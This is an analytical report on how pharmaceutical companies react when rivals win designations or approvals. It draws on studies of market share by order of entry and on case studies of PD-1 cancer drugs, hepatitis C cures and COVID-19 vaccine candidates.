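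Many of these companies shifted their effort to other projects. Among highly exposed companies, those with a rival that had recently received a designation in a crowded market were 3.8 percentage points more likely than the others to start a new project in a given quarter. The increase was 3.2 points for projects in less competitive markets and 2.1 points for those in more competitive ones.

Existing projects followed a similar pattern. When a designation affected a highly exposed company in a crowded market, its Phase II projects for other diseases advanced about 29% faster if those diseases had few competing projects, and about 28% more slowly if they had many. The speedup was only marginally significant.

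Total research spending did not clearly change, which is consistent with companies moving money between projects. When a company stops working on a disease, patients with that disease lose the same potential treatment whether the company cuts its research budget or spends the money elsewhere.

Rivals that already had an approved drug for the disease also responded differently. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than other rivals to buy a company or a drug in a given quarter, and they spent down their cash and took on more debt. Rivals without an approved drug made fewer acquisitions and held more cash. Vickers's model of an established firm defending its market against a newcomer would predict a difference like this. But companies with approved drugs may also find it easier to borrow, so their response doesn't necessarily reflect a stronger wish to stay in the market.

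These purchases make exits harder to count. If an established company buys a trailing competitor's drug and continues the trials, the project continues even though the competitor has left the race. The buyer may instead shut the project down. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found the same overall pattern after removing acquired projects, so such closures do not explain their main result.

### Whether it matters who succeeded

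A trial that has just begun has no results, but the company running it may have good reasons to think the drug will work. In *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, Zhang (2024) found that companies invested less in a field of medicine after a strong rival announced that it was starting an early-phase trial there, and more after a weak rival did.

Zhang expected both responses, based on models of two-stage races. A strong rival that completes an early stage is likely to finish first, so its progress mainly discourages others. A weak rival's progress also suggests that the problem is solvable, but the rival is easier to beat. In the running example, if news of a trial raises the company's chance of success from 20% to 25%, the company should continue if its expected prize stays above $600 million, which is more likely when the rival is weak.

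However, strong rivals may not always discourage competitors more than weak ones do. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found that competitors were, if anything, more discouraged when the first designation in a market went to a company with no approved drugs than when it went to an established one.

The different kinds of news may explain the conflict. When a trial begins, other companies have little to judge it by except the sponsor's reputation. A designation reflects the FDA's judgement of clinical evidence, so the sponsor's reputation matters less. Success by a company with no approved drugs may also surprise competitors more, and so change their plans more.

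Research by Markou, Kavadias and Oraiopoulos on how drug companies choose projects also distinguishes rivals' decisions from their results. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), companies pay close attention to rivals' early investment and testing, but only a successful clinical proof of concept really matters. This is the first convincing evidence that a drug works in patients, and it usually comes from Phase II. The article advises companies to be cautious about inferring much from rivals' decisions.

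A company that stops because a large competitor has entered its field may therefore be reacting to weak evidence. But the competitor's money and experience are still a threat, even if it has chosen the wrong drug.

### Do first-in-class approvals drive rivals out?

Very little direct evidence shows how first-in-class approvals affect rival projects, and the closest studies do not suggest that such an approval usually leads most rivals to drop theirs. A direct test would identify the first approved drug for each mechanism and track which other projects ended, including those that companies dropped quietly. It would also separate projects with the same mechanism from other projects for the same disease. None of the studies of rivals' successes discussed here does all of this.

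Rao's study comes closest to measuring abandonment because it records exits. But its main sample covers only large companies' projects from 1995 onwards, so the first launch in the data may not be the first drug for the disease or the first with its mechanism. Kao's research on approvals, which later appeared as *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, measured whether competitors reported their trial results, not whether they kept working on their drugs.

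Garfinkel and Hammoudeh come closest to studying the period before a first approval, because they looked separately at diseases that had no approved drug when a rival received its designation. On average, other companies' projects were about 56% more likely to advance afterwards. In less competitive markets, the rate of advancement roughly tripled, perhaps because the designation showed that the disease could be treated.

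In crowded markets without an approved drug, the rate fell by about 89%. This is the largest discouraging effect in the study, but the sample was small, and Garfinkel and Hammoudeh suspect that a few unusual cases strongly influenced the result. No project in this group that shared the winner's technology advanced, so the data provide no useful estimate of how such projects respond.

The designated drugs that later became very successful give a rough indication of what happened once a strong competitor was on sale. Of the 487 projects that received designations, 100 led to drugs with annual sales of at least $1 billion. In those drugs' markets, companies started more projects after the designation, the number of projects in development grew, and sales did not become significantly more concentrated. One of Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's examples is Harvoni, Gilead Sciences' hepatitis C drug, which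 received a designation in 2013. Companies then began more than 30 hepatitis C projects, over half of which shared a target with Harvoni.

These figures show that a very successful drug does not stop others from entering, but many competitors could still have left. If 20 companies abandon old projects and 30 start new ones, the number of projects grows by ten even though the first drug drove out many of its original competitors. Successful drugs also tend to be in large markets that would attract new projects anyway.

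A first approval does not legally close the market to other drugs. The FDA typically gives an approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights, but these mainly keep out copies, and a company with a different molecule can still seek approval using its own trials. Hsu and colleagues expect companies to gain little from the details of rivals' successes because of these rights. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, however, estimate that roughly 60% or more of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines compete with similar, separately patented drugs. A trailing company with a sound drug can therefore usually still enter the market, and its decision depends on how many patients it can win from the first drug and at what price.

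## How much of the market later drugs win

For a drug that arrives after the first winner, the residual prize is the sum of the yearly profits from sales, discounted to the date of launch:

Residual prize = Σ (Q × s × m − a) / (1 + r)^t

Q is the number of patients taking any drug in the class in year t, and s is the later drug's share of them. The yearly profit per patient, after manufacturing costs and discounts to insurers, is m. The yearly marketing cost is a, and the discount rate is r. The prize excludes the cost of the remaining trials.

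Suppose a drug class has a million patients. The later drug wins 15% of them and earns $700 a year on each, before marketing costs of $40 million a year. That leaves an annual profit of $65 million. Ten years of that profit, at a 10% discount rate, are worth about $400 million, the reduced prize in the running example. If insurers demand a lower price and the profit per patient falls by a fifth, the prize falls by about a third, to $270 million, because marketing costs stay the same. With a 50% chance of success, the company in that example breaks even on a prize of $300 million, so it should now stop.

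Most studies measure market share or sales, because companies rarely publish the profit on a single drug.

### Order of entry and delay

*Order of Market Entry*, a summary of marketing research, gives a rule of thumb that a product's market share is about the first product's share divided by the square root of the later product's place in the order of entry. The rule fits packaged consumer goods and prescription ulcer drugs. In a class of five drugs, it predicts that the first will have 31% of the market, the second 22% and the fifth 14%.

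Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, found a weaker effect. They examined 492 drugs in 131 classes, launched between 1986 and 2012, and compared their shares of sales ten years after the first launch in the class. On average, the first drug's share was 6 percentage points higher than an equal split. In a class of four, that would mean 31% for the first drug and an average of 23% for each of the others. Drugs that launched fifth did not do much worse than those that launched second.

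The first drug was the best seller in fewer than half of the classes. Any one follower could still have had worse odds than a first drug, because the sample had 361 followers. If followers had been the best sellers in half of the classes, about 18% of followers would have been best sellers, compared with 50% of first drugs.

A head start of a year or less gave the first drug no advantage, while three years or more gave it a sizeable one. First drugs from large companies held over ten percentage points more than an equal share of the market, and those from other companies held less than an equal share. The average advantage grew from five points for launches up to the year 2000 to ten points for later ones.

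Followers may also need years to catch up. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, found that first drugs had a market share about 23 percentage points higher than followers' during their first five years on the market. A slow start reduces what a follower can earn even if it eventually catches up, because its patents will expire.

Later drugs might sell less because they are worse. To rule this out, Régnier and Ridley (2015), in *Forecasting Market Share in the United States Pharmaceutical Market*, studied 50 later drugs that offered little or no improvement over existing ones, mostly according to American and French authorities. The table applies their formula for a drug's highest share of prescriptions in its first four years, using the average share of marketing for each place in the order of entry. It assumes that a third drug eventually follows the second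 onto the market.

| Place in the order | Share of the class's marketing | Peak share if six months behind the previous drug | Peak share if two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Third | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Fourth | 24% | 11% | 12% |

Delay matters mainly for the second drug, which loses 0.9 percentage points of market share for each extra quarter of delay. Much of the gap between the second and third drugs comes from marketing. A second drug two years behind the first would peak at 34% of the market, but at only 23% if its company did the same share of the marketing as the average third entrant's company.

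### How far behind followers are

The gap between the first drug in a class and later ones has shrunk. Applied Clinical Trials' *Me-Too's Struggle* (2010) reported Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development research showing that first drugs had the market to themselves for an average of nine years in the 1960s, but only 2.3 years in the 2000s. A later Tufts study, DiMasi and Chakravarthy's *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (2016), found a median gap of 2.7 years between the first and second approvals.

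Most of these followers were already in development when the first drug won approval. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that in classes whose first approval came between 2005 and 2011, 90% of the later entrants had reached human trials by the time of that approval, 83% Phase II and 57% Phase III. Many of their developers had therefore already paid for much of the work.

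### First or best

A better drug can make up for a late start. In 2013, Schulze and Ringel, of the Boston Consulting Group, compared the advantages of being first and being best, using 53 drugs in 15 classes. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* summarises the results. A clearly better drug that came second earned 12% less than one that was both first and best, while an average drug that came first earned 8% less. But the article also puts an average first drug at only 40% of that best case. These figures conflict, so they don't show which advantage matters more.

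The figures on delay are clearer. Among drugs with strong benefits, those that arrived two to five years after the first earned 38% of the best case, and those that arrived more than five years after it earned about 17%. The sample was small, so each figure must rest on only a few drugs.

Earlier followers seem to have done better. *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* (2023) cites a 2006 analysis by the investor Bruce Booth, in which drugs that arrived two to five years after the first had the highest median sales. The 2023 paper also finds that about 30% of drugs with yearly sales above $1 billion were first-in-class. First-in-class drugs made up a similar share of approvals between 1987 and 2011 (32%), so coming first did little to make a drug a big seller.

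More crowded drug classes may explain why it is now harder for later drugs to win market share. pharmaphorum's *Is the launch environment really more competitive now?* compares leading drug classes from two periods. In the 1997–2005 classes, a new drug arrived about every three years, and each of the first five averaged more than 10% of the class's sales two years after launch. In the 2015–2021 classes, almost one new drug arrived each year, and only the first three averaged more than 10%.

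The largest recent sample comes from L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* (2025), which covers 189 later entrants approved in the United States between 2012 and 2023. Those launched within two years of the first drug averaged about $1.12 billion in American sales in their fifth year, including some forecasts, while those launched later averaged about $380 million. Stronger companies may also be faster, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

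Only 22 of the 189 later drugs did better against the first drug than their order of entry would predict, and most of the 22 were clearly more effective or safer. Small companies sold more than 40 of the later drugs, none of which was among the 22. Viking's wish for a larger partner makes sense given that record.

### Price and the choices of insurers

American insurers usually let pharmacy benefit managers, companies that negotiate discounts with manufacturers, choose which drugs to cover. Until 2012 these managers generally covered every approved drug, although patients paid more for some than for others. They then began to exclude expensive drugs that had cheaper substitutes. *Insurance Design and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Agha, Kim and Li, 2020) estimates from Medicare claims that a drug's sales fell by 24% for each manager that excluded it.

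One such drug was Edarbi, a blood pressure medicine from the Japanese company Takeda. It won American approval in 2011, and the two largest managers excluded it almost at once because patients could take similar drugs. By September 2013 Takeda had decided to sell the American rights, though it kept the rights in Japan and elsewhere.

The threat of exclusion also helps managers obtain larger discounts, so a later drug can keep its share and still lose much of its profit. A company can also accept a lower price to win more patients. In *Drug Rebates and Formulary Design*, Olssen and Demirer studied cholesterol drugs in 2010 Medicare plans. They estimate that plans would have given two leading brands preferred status 19 percentage points more often if discounts had lowered prices to Canadian levels.

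Later drugs often start at a lower price as well. *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* followed nine groups of drugs that worked in the same way and found that launch prices generally fell with time since the first launch.

Agha, Kim and Li used the exclusions to test how companies respond when less of the market is left for later drugs. They compared drug classes at high and low risk of exclusion before and after the policy began. In their 2020 draft, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in risk reduced new development by 5%. Their estimate in a later version, Agha, Kim and Li (2022), was 11%. Development fell most among early projects, which fits Rao's finding that a rival's launch deters firms from entering more than it makes firms already in late trials quit. The comparison can't show whether total research fell, because some companies may have moved their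 money to classes at lower risk.

### Statins and a class where the first drug kept its lead

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are the standard example of a late entrant winning. Merck's lovastatin (Mevacor) became the first approved statin in 1987. Pravachol followed in November 1991, Zocor in January 1992, and atorvastatin (Lipitor), the fifth statin, in January 1997, according to the Quirk's article *Forecasting new product market potential in the pharmaceutical industry*.

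Two years after its launch, Lipitor had 41% of worldwide statin sales, according to pharmaphorum. That is about three times the share the square-root rule predicts for the fifth of five drugs. Its peak yearly sales were double those of any other statin, which Reuters Events attributes to its medical advantage. *Pharmaceutical blockbusters* puts its total sales at more than $150 billion and says it still brought in about $1.6 billion a year 25 years after its launch.

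Lipitor also had favourable conditions. It was a pill for a common condition, and Cha and Yu found that the first drug's advantage is weaker for pills and for medicines that general practitioners prescribe. Competitors arrived slowly, and pharmacy benefit managers did not start excluding drugs until 15 years later.

Later drugs did much worse among DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes pills. L.E.K. Consulting's *First vs. Best in Class* reports that Januvia, the first of four, still had 74% of the class in 2020. One later drug had 19%, and the other two had about 3% each. A standard industry benchmark would have given Januvia 35% and each of the others between 19% and 25%. With a 3% share, the drug in the opening example would earn $21 million a year before marketing, about half of what its marketing costs.

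Both classes are pills for common, long-term conditions, so the kind of market probably doesn't explain the difference. L.E.K. Consulting attributes it to the later diabetes pills offering little that Januvia didn't. It argues that average shares hide two different outcomes. If followers are no better, the first drug often keeps more than 60% of the class and each follower usually gets less than 20%. A clearly better follower can win most of the market, as the blood thinner Eliquis did with 70% against the earlier Xarelto.

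### Novel drugs and the drugs that follow them

Even the first statin, Merck's lovastatin, built on another company's work. In the late 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo found that the compound compactin lowered cholesterol in animals, but dropped it because of adverse effects. Lovastatin, a chemical relative of compactin, led to Zocor and Lipitor.

In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern across the industry. They scored each drug's novelty by how much its molecule differed from those already tested in humans. They counted a later drug as a successor if its molecule was very similar to an earlier drug's and its development began after the earlier drug had entered human trials. If several earlier drugs were similar enough, they counted the later drug as a successor only to the oldest.

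Drugs one standard deviation more novel had 0.10 more successors, against an average of 0.35. Their successors also brought in about $2.2 million more a year, a rise of 32%. Successors to drugs that had not won approval earned more in total than successors to approved drugs, over $16 billion a year against about $10 billion, because far more drugs had not won approval.

A similar molecule doesn't prove that the later company learned from the earlier drug. Some successors were new forms of an old medicine, such as slow-release pills, though leaving these out barely changed the results. The findings suggest that novel drugs leave profitable opportunities for other companies. They are weaker evidence of whether firms already in a race stay in it, because the successors started after the earlier drug had reached human trials.

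### Why the average follower is a poor guide

Data on market shares and sales cover only drugs that reached the market. In Frankel and colleagues' data, 7,938 drugs entered human trials and 1,379 won approval. A company estimating its residual prize shouldn't count the failures as drugs that earned nothing, because its estimated chance of success already allows for failure. The missing drugs that matter are the ones that would have worked but were dropped because companies expected poor sales.

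Suppose ten companies trail the first drug, and each has a sound drug that would take another $150 million to bring to market. Two of the drugs would earn $1,200 million each, three would earn $400 million each and five would earn $100 million each. If the companies can predict this, the last five stop. The five drugs that reach the market earn an average of $720 million, but all ten would have earned an average of $410 million.

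Suppose another company has a 30% chance of success, the same remaining cost and no idea how well its drug would sell. It would expect to gain $66 million by continuing if it used the survivors' average, but to lose $27 million if it used the average for all ten. Such cases may be common, since Carpenter and colleagues attributed 22% of late-stage failures to business reasons.

The samples add to the problem. Cha and Yu left out drugs with yearly sales below $100 million, and Schulze and Ringel included only classes in which at least one drug had sold more than $600 million in a year. Yet L.E.K. Consulting reports that over 60% of innovative branded drugs approved between 2004 and 2018 never reached $250 million in American revenue.

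The Tufts figures don't measure how many firms persisted, either. They count only later entrants that won approval, so the share already in trials would be 90% no matter how many other projects companies had abandoned.

A company with Phase II results can use them to make a better estimate than the average. If its drug looks no better than the leader's and is more than two years behind, the diabetes pills are a more realistic guide than Lipitor. If its drug is clearly more effective or safer, the average may be too low, and the company may have good reason to continue even from fifth place.

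## Why firms crowded into PD-1 cancer drugs and left hepatitis C

Between December 2013 and December 2014, the FDA approved four drugs that changed how doctors treat hepatitis C and cancer. Gilead Sciences' pills Sovaldi and Harvoni cure hepatitis C. Merck's pembrolizumab (Keytruda) and Bristol Myers Squibb's nivolumab (Opdivo) treat cancer by blocking a protein called PD-1.

Both successes attracted competitors at first. Merck bought a company for its hepatitis C drugs in 2014, and many other hepatitis C projects followed Harvoni's breakthrough designation. But by the end of 2017, Merck and Johnson & Johnson had both stopped developing new hepatitis C drugs, while the number of companies with a PD-1 drug was still growing.

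### How PD-1 drugs work

T cells, the immune cells that can kill tumour cells, carry a protein called PD-1 on their surface. When a matching protein called PD-L1 on another cell attaches to PD-1, it restrains the T cell. This normally protects healthy tissue, but many tumours also carry PD-L1 and so escape attack. A PD-1 drug is an antibody that blocks PD-1, while a PD-L1 drug blocks PD-L1. Either way, as the American Association for Cancer Research explains, the T cells can go back to destroying the tumour.

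PD-1 is a brake on the immune system rather than a feature of one kind of tumour, so a drug that blocks it may work against many cancers. Success in melanoma, the first approved use, gave firms a reason to try the approach in lung, kidney and bladder cancer too.

### From two drugs to ten

By mid-2016 Roche also had a drug of this kind on the American market, and at least five other companies were developing one, according to Fortune (2016). Richard Pazdur, the FDA's senior cancer official, said the attraction was "reduction of risk", because companies preferred a proven approach to an untested one. This is the learning effect, since the first approvals had removed most of the shared technical risk.

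By 2019, six companies each had an approved PD-1 or PD-L1 drug in the United States. *Combinations take centre stage in PD1/PDL1 inhibitor clinical trials* (2021) counted ten such drugs worldwide. The six sold in America had approvals in 17 types of cancer. Chinese companies made at least three of the other four: sintilimab, toripalimab and camrelizumab. All three won their first approvals within about two years, according to Yu, Hodge and colleagues (2020) in *Trends in clinical development for PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors*.

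The number of trials grew even faster. AJMC's *Trials for Cancer Immunotherapies Grow Significantly From 2017 to 2021* (2022) reports 5,683 trials, up 278% since 2017, which implies about 1,500 trials that year. The Cancer Research Institute's *PD-1 / PD-L1 Landscape* gives 4,400 for 2020. Totals depend on what researchers include, and OncLive's *Checkpoint Inhibitor Changes Take Hold*, from about the same time as the AJMC article, gives only "over 2000" registered trials.

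These trial counts also overstate how many trailing firms stayed in the race, because nearly half of the 5,683 trials tested the first two drugs, pembrolizumab (1,481) and nivolumab (1,227). The approvals are better evidence, since every later drug belonged to a company that continued or started after the leaders had won, but they still leave out the companies that quit.

Entering the PD-1 market early paid very well. Merck (2025) reported Keytruda sales of $29.5 billion for 2024, up 18% from 2023, despite a decade of competition from other PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs. In a market that large, even a small share can make a drug worth developing. A drug that sold 3% as much as Keytruda would bring in almost $900 million a year, more than twice the average L.E.K. Consulting found for drugs launched over two years after the first in their class.

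The first few competitors didn't start a price war either, at least in public. In 2016 all three American drugs had list prices of about $150,000 a year, though list prices exclude the discounts insurers negotiate.

### The charge of wasteful duplication

In 2016, Pazdur asked whether the industry should spend the money on more novel drugs. In 2021, he and his FDA colleague Julia Beaver complained in *The Wild West of Checkpoint Inhibitor Development* of "a stampede of commercial sponsors, clinical trials and redundant development plans", as quoted in Pink Sheet's *Rx For Immuno-Oncology Excess*. Duplicate trials use up patients as well as money, and the Cancer Research Institute identified recruitment as a potential problem in 2018.

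Firms crowded into PD-1 drugs because there was a great deal left to test. The drugs could be tried against many types of cancer and in combination with other drugs. Yu and colleagues found 295 other drug targets under study in combination with PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs. Many countries also had no such drug, or couldn't afford the American ones.

This is a better defence of the number of trials than of the number of drugs. Merck can test pembrolizumab in another cancer without anyone inventing another antibody. A company may still want its own antibody, because a rival whose drug is used in a combination collects part of the revenue. That is a sound commercial reason to make a near-copy, but it doesn't show that patients gain from one.

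The FDA has since made it harder to enter late. Beaver and Pazdur warned companies not to rely on trials without a comparison group in patients whose earlier treatments had failed. In early 2022 the agency objected to sintilimab, which Eli Lilly and Innovent, the drug's Chinese developer, wanted to sell in the United States for lung cancer. Their main trial took place entirely in China and compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients could already get pembrolizumab. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to require more evidence, and the agency turned the drug down.

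A company in that position must run a new multi-country trial against the market leader. If this doubled the remaining cost in the running example from $150 million to $300 million, a company with a 50% chance of success would need a prize of $600 million instead of $300 million. Regulators can therefore discourage followers even when the leader has left plenty of the market open.

### Ivonescimab and the race to replace PD-1 drugs

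Pembrolizumab left room for a better drug, because advanced cancer eventually progresses in most patients. One way to improve on it was to also block VEGF, a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels. Companies were already pairing PD-1 drugs with separate VEGF drugs, and the Cancer Research Institute reported a steep rise in such combinations in 2020. Ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso, blocks both proteins with a single antibody. In 2022 the American company Summit Therapeutics licensed it for the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan in a deal worth up to $5 billion, according to MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026).

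The table shows the main results in lung cancer. Squamous cancer is a common form of the disease, and mutations in the EGFR gene drive some other lung tumours.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Time before the cancer progressed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi-2 | 398 untreated patients, all in China | Ivonescimab v pembrolizumab | 11.1 v 5.8 months | 30.8 v 22.6 months |
| HARMONi-6 | Untreated squamous cancer | Ivonescimab v tislelizumab (another PD-1 drug), both with chemotherapy | – | 27.9 v 23.7 months |
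| HARMONi | EGFR mutation, after a targeted drug had stopped working | Ivonescimab plus chemotherapy v chemotherapy | Over 2 months longer | No clear gain initially |
| HARMONi-3 | 603 patients with untreated squamous cancer, in Asia and the West | Ivonescimab v pembrolizumab, both with chemotherapy | 4.0 months longer | Favourable trend, follow-up continuing |

HARMONi-2's first result, in 2024, was an unusual rival success because it threatened the leaders as well as the followers. The leaders responded by joining the new race. Within a year, Merck had licensed a similar antibody from the Chinese company LaNova, and Bristol Myers Squibb had agreed to develop one with Germany's BioNTech. Pfizer, which had been a minor competitor in PD-L1 drugs, licensed another from China's 3SBio.

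These companies committed themselves before anyone knew whether ivonescimab helped patients live longer. The survival results came in 2026. CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) reported a 34% lower risk of death in HARMONi-6. The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026) reported a 27% reduction in HARMONi-2 (95% confidence interval, 5% to 43%).

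On 15 November 2026, the FDA nevertheless rejected ivonescimab for patients with EGFR mutations. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, reported that the agency did not consider slower tumour growth enough without longer survival. Summit's shares fell 10% the next morning and Akeso's fell 22%.

Two weeks later Summit announced that HARMONi-3 had succeeded on its first main measure. Ivonescimab cut the risk of progression or death by 30%, with similar results in Asia and the West, according to OncLive's *Ivonescimab Plus Chemo Meets PFS End Point in First-Line Squamous NSCLC* (2026). Serious drug-related side effects were more common with ivonescimab, at 31% against 23%. The trial avoids two of the FDA's objections to sintilimab, because it was international and used pembrolizumab as the comparison. But its survival result is still to come, and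 the November rejection suggests that approval could depend on it. Companies developing similar antibodies share that risk.

### How a cure used up the market for hepatitis C drugs

Hepatitis C is a virus that can destroy the liver over decades. Johnson & Johnson was an early leader in treating it. Its Janssen division had helped develop telaprevir, the first drug of its class, and then launched a successor, simeprevir. Gilead's pills worked much better than these earlier treatments, and AbbVie soon had a competing cure. By 2017 the standard treatments took 8 to 12 weeks and cured 92% to 100% of patients, according to Janssen (2017).

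Gilead's sales peaked within two years of Sovaldi's approval. The 2015 figure below comes from BioPharma Dive, and the others from Gilead's own results.

| Year | Gilead's hepatitis C sales | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $19 billion | – |
| 2016 | $14.8 billion | Merck launched its own cure, Zepatier |
| 2017 | $9.1 billion | AbbVie launched Mavyret; Johnson & Johnson and Merck ended their development programmes |
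| 2018 | $3.7 billion | Merck cut Zepatier's price by 60% |

The followers had plenty of warning that the hepatitis C market was shrinking. In February 2017 Gilead predicted hepatitis C sales of $7.5 billion to $9 billion for the year, at least $3 billion below what investors expected, BioWorld reported. The same month Merck wrote off $2.9 billion of the value of uprifosbuvir, a drug it had obtained by buying Idenix for $3.9 billion. Fierce Pharma's *Merck swallows $2.9B write-down of experimental hep C drug as market plummets* reports that Merck now valued the drug at only $240 million. Merck cited lower expectations for prices and the market, and changes to the "product profile", but said that neither safety nor efficacy was to blame, according to BioCentury's *Merck uprifosbuvir news* (2017). Merck continued the trials for the time being.

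In August 2017 AbbVie won approval for Mavyret and priced a standard course at $24,600, below the older drugs from Gilead, Merck and AbbVie itself (Lombardo, 2017, *Merck Abandons New Hepatitis C Drugs Amid Crowded Market*). Johnson & Johnson stopped developing new hepatitis C drugs on 11 September, and Merck did the same on 29 September.

Johnson & Johnson's exit from hepatitis C is one of the clearest examples of discouragement in the drug industry. Its subsidiary Janssen said it was stopping because highly effective treatments were increasingly available, but its own treatment also seems to have been excellent. Janssen's partner, Achillion, reported that the three-drug combination had cleared the virus in 98.9% of patients after only six weeks, though the trial left out one of the main strains. If the treatment had a 90% chance of approval and would have cost another $150 million to bring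 to market, Johnson & Johnson would have broken even on a prize of only $167 million. It must therefore have expected the treatment to earn very little, or had much better uses for the money.

Janssen also let the Phase II trials finish, so a count of terminated trials would miss this exit.

Merck's decision is harder to interpret because Merck (2017) cited both its Phase II efficacy data and the "evolving marketplace". Scrip (2017) reported that an analyst at the investment bank Leerink suspected safety problems had also played a part. Merck already valued the drug so low that either Mavyret's launch or the drug's disappointing trial results could have been enough to end its development.

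Leerink expected the two exits to help the survivors, predicting that Gilead and AbbVie would form a stable duopoly and that prices would stop falling almost immediately. Instead, Gilead's hepatitis C sales fell by another 59% in 2018, which the company blamed on lower prices, increased competition and fewer patients starting treatment. Merck's exit did not remove a competitor, because Merck had stopped developing new drugs but was still selling Zepatier. Axios' *The rise and fall of hepatitis C drug sales* (2019) reported that AbbVie's Mavyret had overtaken Gilead's drugs and that Merck remained far behind both companies despite its price cut. Gilead was still reporting lower hepatitis C prices for 2025.

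A cure can quickly shrink its own market. Suppose a disease has a million patients and 30,000 people catch it each year. If companies cure a quarter of the remaining patients every year, they treat 250,000 people in the first year but only about 100,000 in the fifth. Eventually they treat about 30,000 a year, matching the number of new infections. If the price also halves by the fifth year, the market's annual revenue is 80% below its first-year level. A company that launches then competes for a share of what remains, and has fewer potential patients each time a rival cures someone.

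### What separates the two cases

| | PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs | Hepatitis C drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 17 types of cancer in the US by early 2021 | One disease, with several strains |
| Room for improvement | Ivonescimab nearly doubled the time before progression compared with pembrolizumab | Existing drugs cured 92–100% of patients |
| Demand | New patients every year, often treated for many months | Each cure removes a patient for good |
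| Price competition | First three drugs had the same list price | Mavyret undercut older drugs; Merck cut its price by 60% |

In September 2017 Merck was expanding the use of its PD-1 drug Keytruda while giving up on new hepatitis C drugs, so the character of the companies doesn't explain why firms treated the two fields differently. Johnson & Johnson made a similar distinction within its liver research, moving its effort from hepatitis C to hepatitis B, which affected more than 250 million people and had no cure.

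All four features favoured followers in PD-1 and worked against them in hepatitis C, so these two cases can't show which mattered most. The features also affect one another. When several drugs cure nearly everyone, doctors have little reason to prefer one, and insurers can demand large discounts from all of them. Cancer drugs approved for different tumours are harder to substitute for each other.

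Statins and the diabetes pills that followed Januvia both treat long-term conditions, so demand for them lasted. Lipitor was clearly better than earlier statins, but the later diabetes pills were not clearly better than Januvia. Lasting demand is therefore not enough to make a late entry worthwhile if the first drug leaves little to improve and later drugs have no other uses.

Gilead and AbbVie still had patients left to treat. Axios noted in 2019 that many people with hepatitis C were still untreated, partly because insurers restricted coverage. Another pill with the same cure rate as the existing drugs would not have reached those patients, so it could not have earned money from them.

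## COVID-19 vaccine developers after the first authorisations

On 2 December 2020 Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Vaccinations began six days later, according to *The potential health and economic value of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination alongside physical distancing*. The United States authorised the same vaccine that month, along with one from the American company Moderna. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that cells follow to make a piece of the virus, which prepares the immune system for infection. No mRNA vaccine had reached the market before. Dozens of other developers now knew they had lost the race to be first, and those working on mRNA vaccines also knew that the technology, which had been in doubt, worked.

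In its *COVID-19 vaccine tracker and landscape*, the World Health Organization (WHO) listed every candidate it could find. The table shows the WHO's counts on five dates, as quoted in *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, the British study above, *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on patients with chronic kidney disease*, *COVID-19 Vaccines* and *Advances in virus-like particle-based SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*.

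| Date | In human trials | Not yet in human trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2020 | 60 | 172 | 232 |
| 12 March 2021 | 81 | 182 | 263 |
| 27 August 2021 | 112 | 184 | 296 |
| 30 August 2022 | 170 | 198 | 368 |
| 30 March 2023 | 183 | 199 | 382 |

The number of vaccines in human trials tripled after the first authorisations, but this increase overstates how many other developers continued. The total of 183 includes vaccines already in use and, according to *Trends in COVID-19 Vaccine Development*, a combination of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with the tuberculosis vaccine BCG. WHO explains how it finds new candidates but mentions no rule for removing abandoned ones, so the totals may include projects that had ended.

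RNA vaccines' share of the candidates in human trials doubled from 12% (7 of 60) at the end of 2020 to 24% (43 of 183) by March 2023. Only 22 other RNA candidates had been in laboratory work at the end of 2020, so at least 14 of the 43 joined the list after the first mRNA vaccines succeeded. The learning effect would produce this shift, although some of the newcomers may be updated versions of the leaders' own vaccines.

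### Why developers stopped

*SARS-CoV-2* reviews 40 vaccine candidates, including 13 that their developers abandoned. The table groups these 13 by the main reason they were abandoned. It follows the review except for Imperial College London's vaccine, where the college's account differs.

| Main reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weak immune response | Merck's V590 and V591, Altimmune's nasal spray AdCOVID, IVX-411, GX-19N |
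| Other developers' vaccines were available | Sanofi's MRT5500, Imperial's COVAC1, Iran's Fakhravac |
| The developer had another vaccine of its own | Kazakhstan's QazCoVac-P, SK Bioscience's NBP2001 |
| Side effects, and the success of other vaccines and treatments | OSE's CoVepiT |
| False positive results in HIV tests | University of Queensland's V451 |
| None given | OncoSec's CORVax12 |

At most four of the 13 projects ended mainly or partly because a rival had succeeded. Fakhravac is a borderline case because Iran had already authorised it. Iran stopped producing it a month after authorisation, in October 2021, as Iranians turned to imported vaccines.

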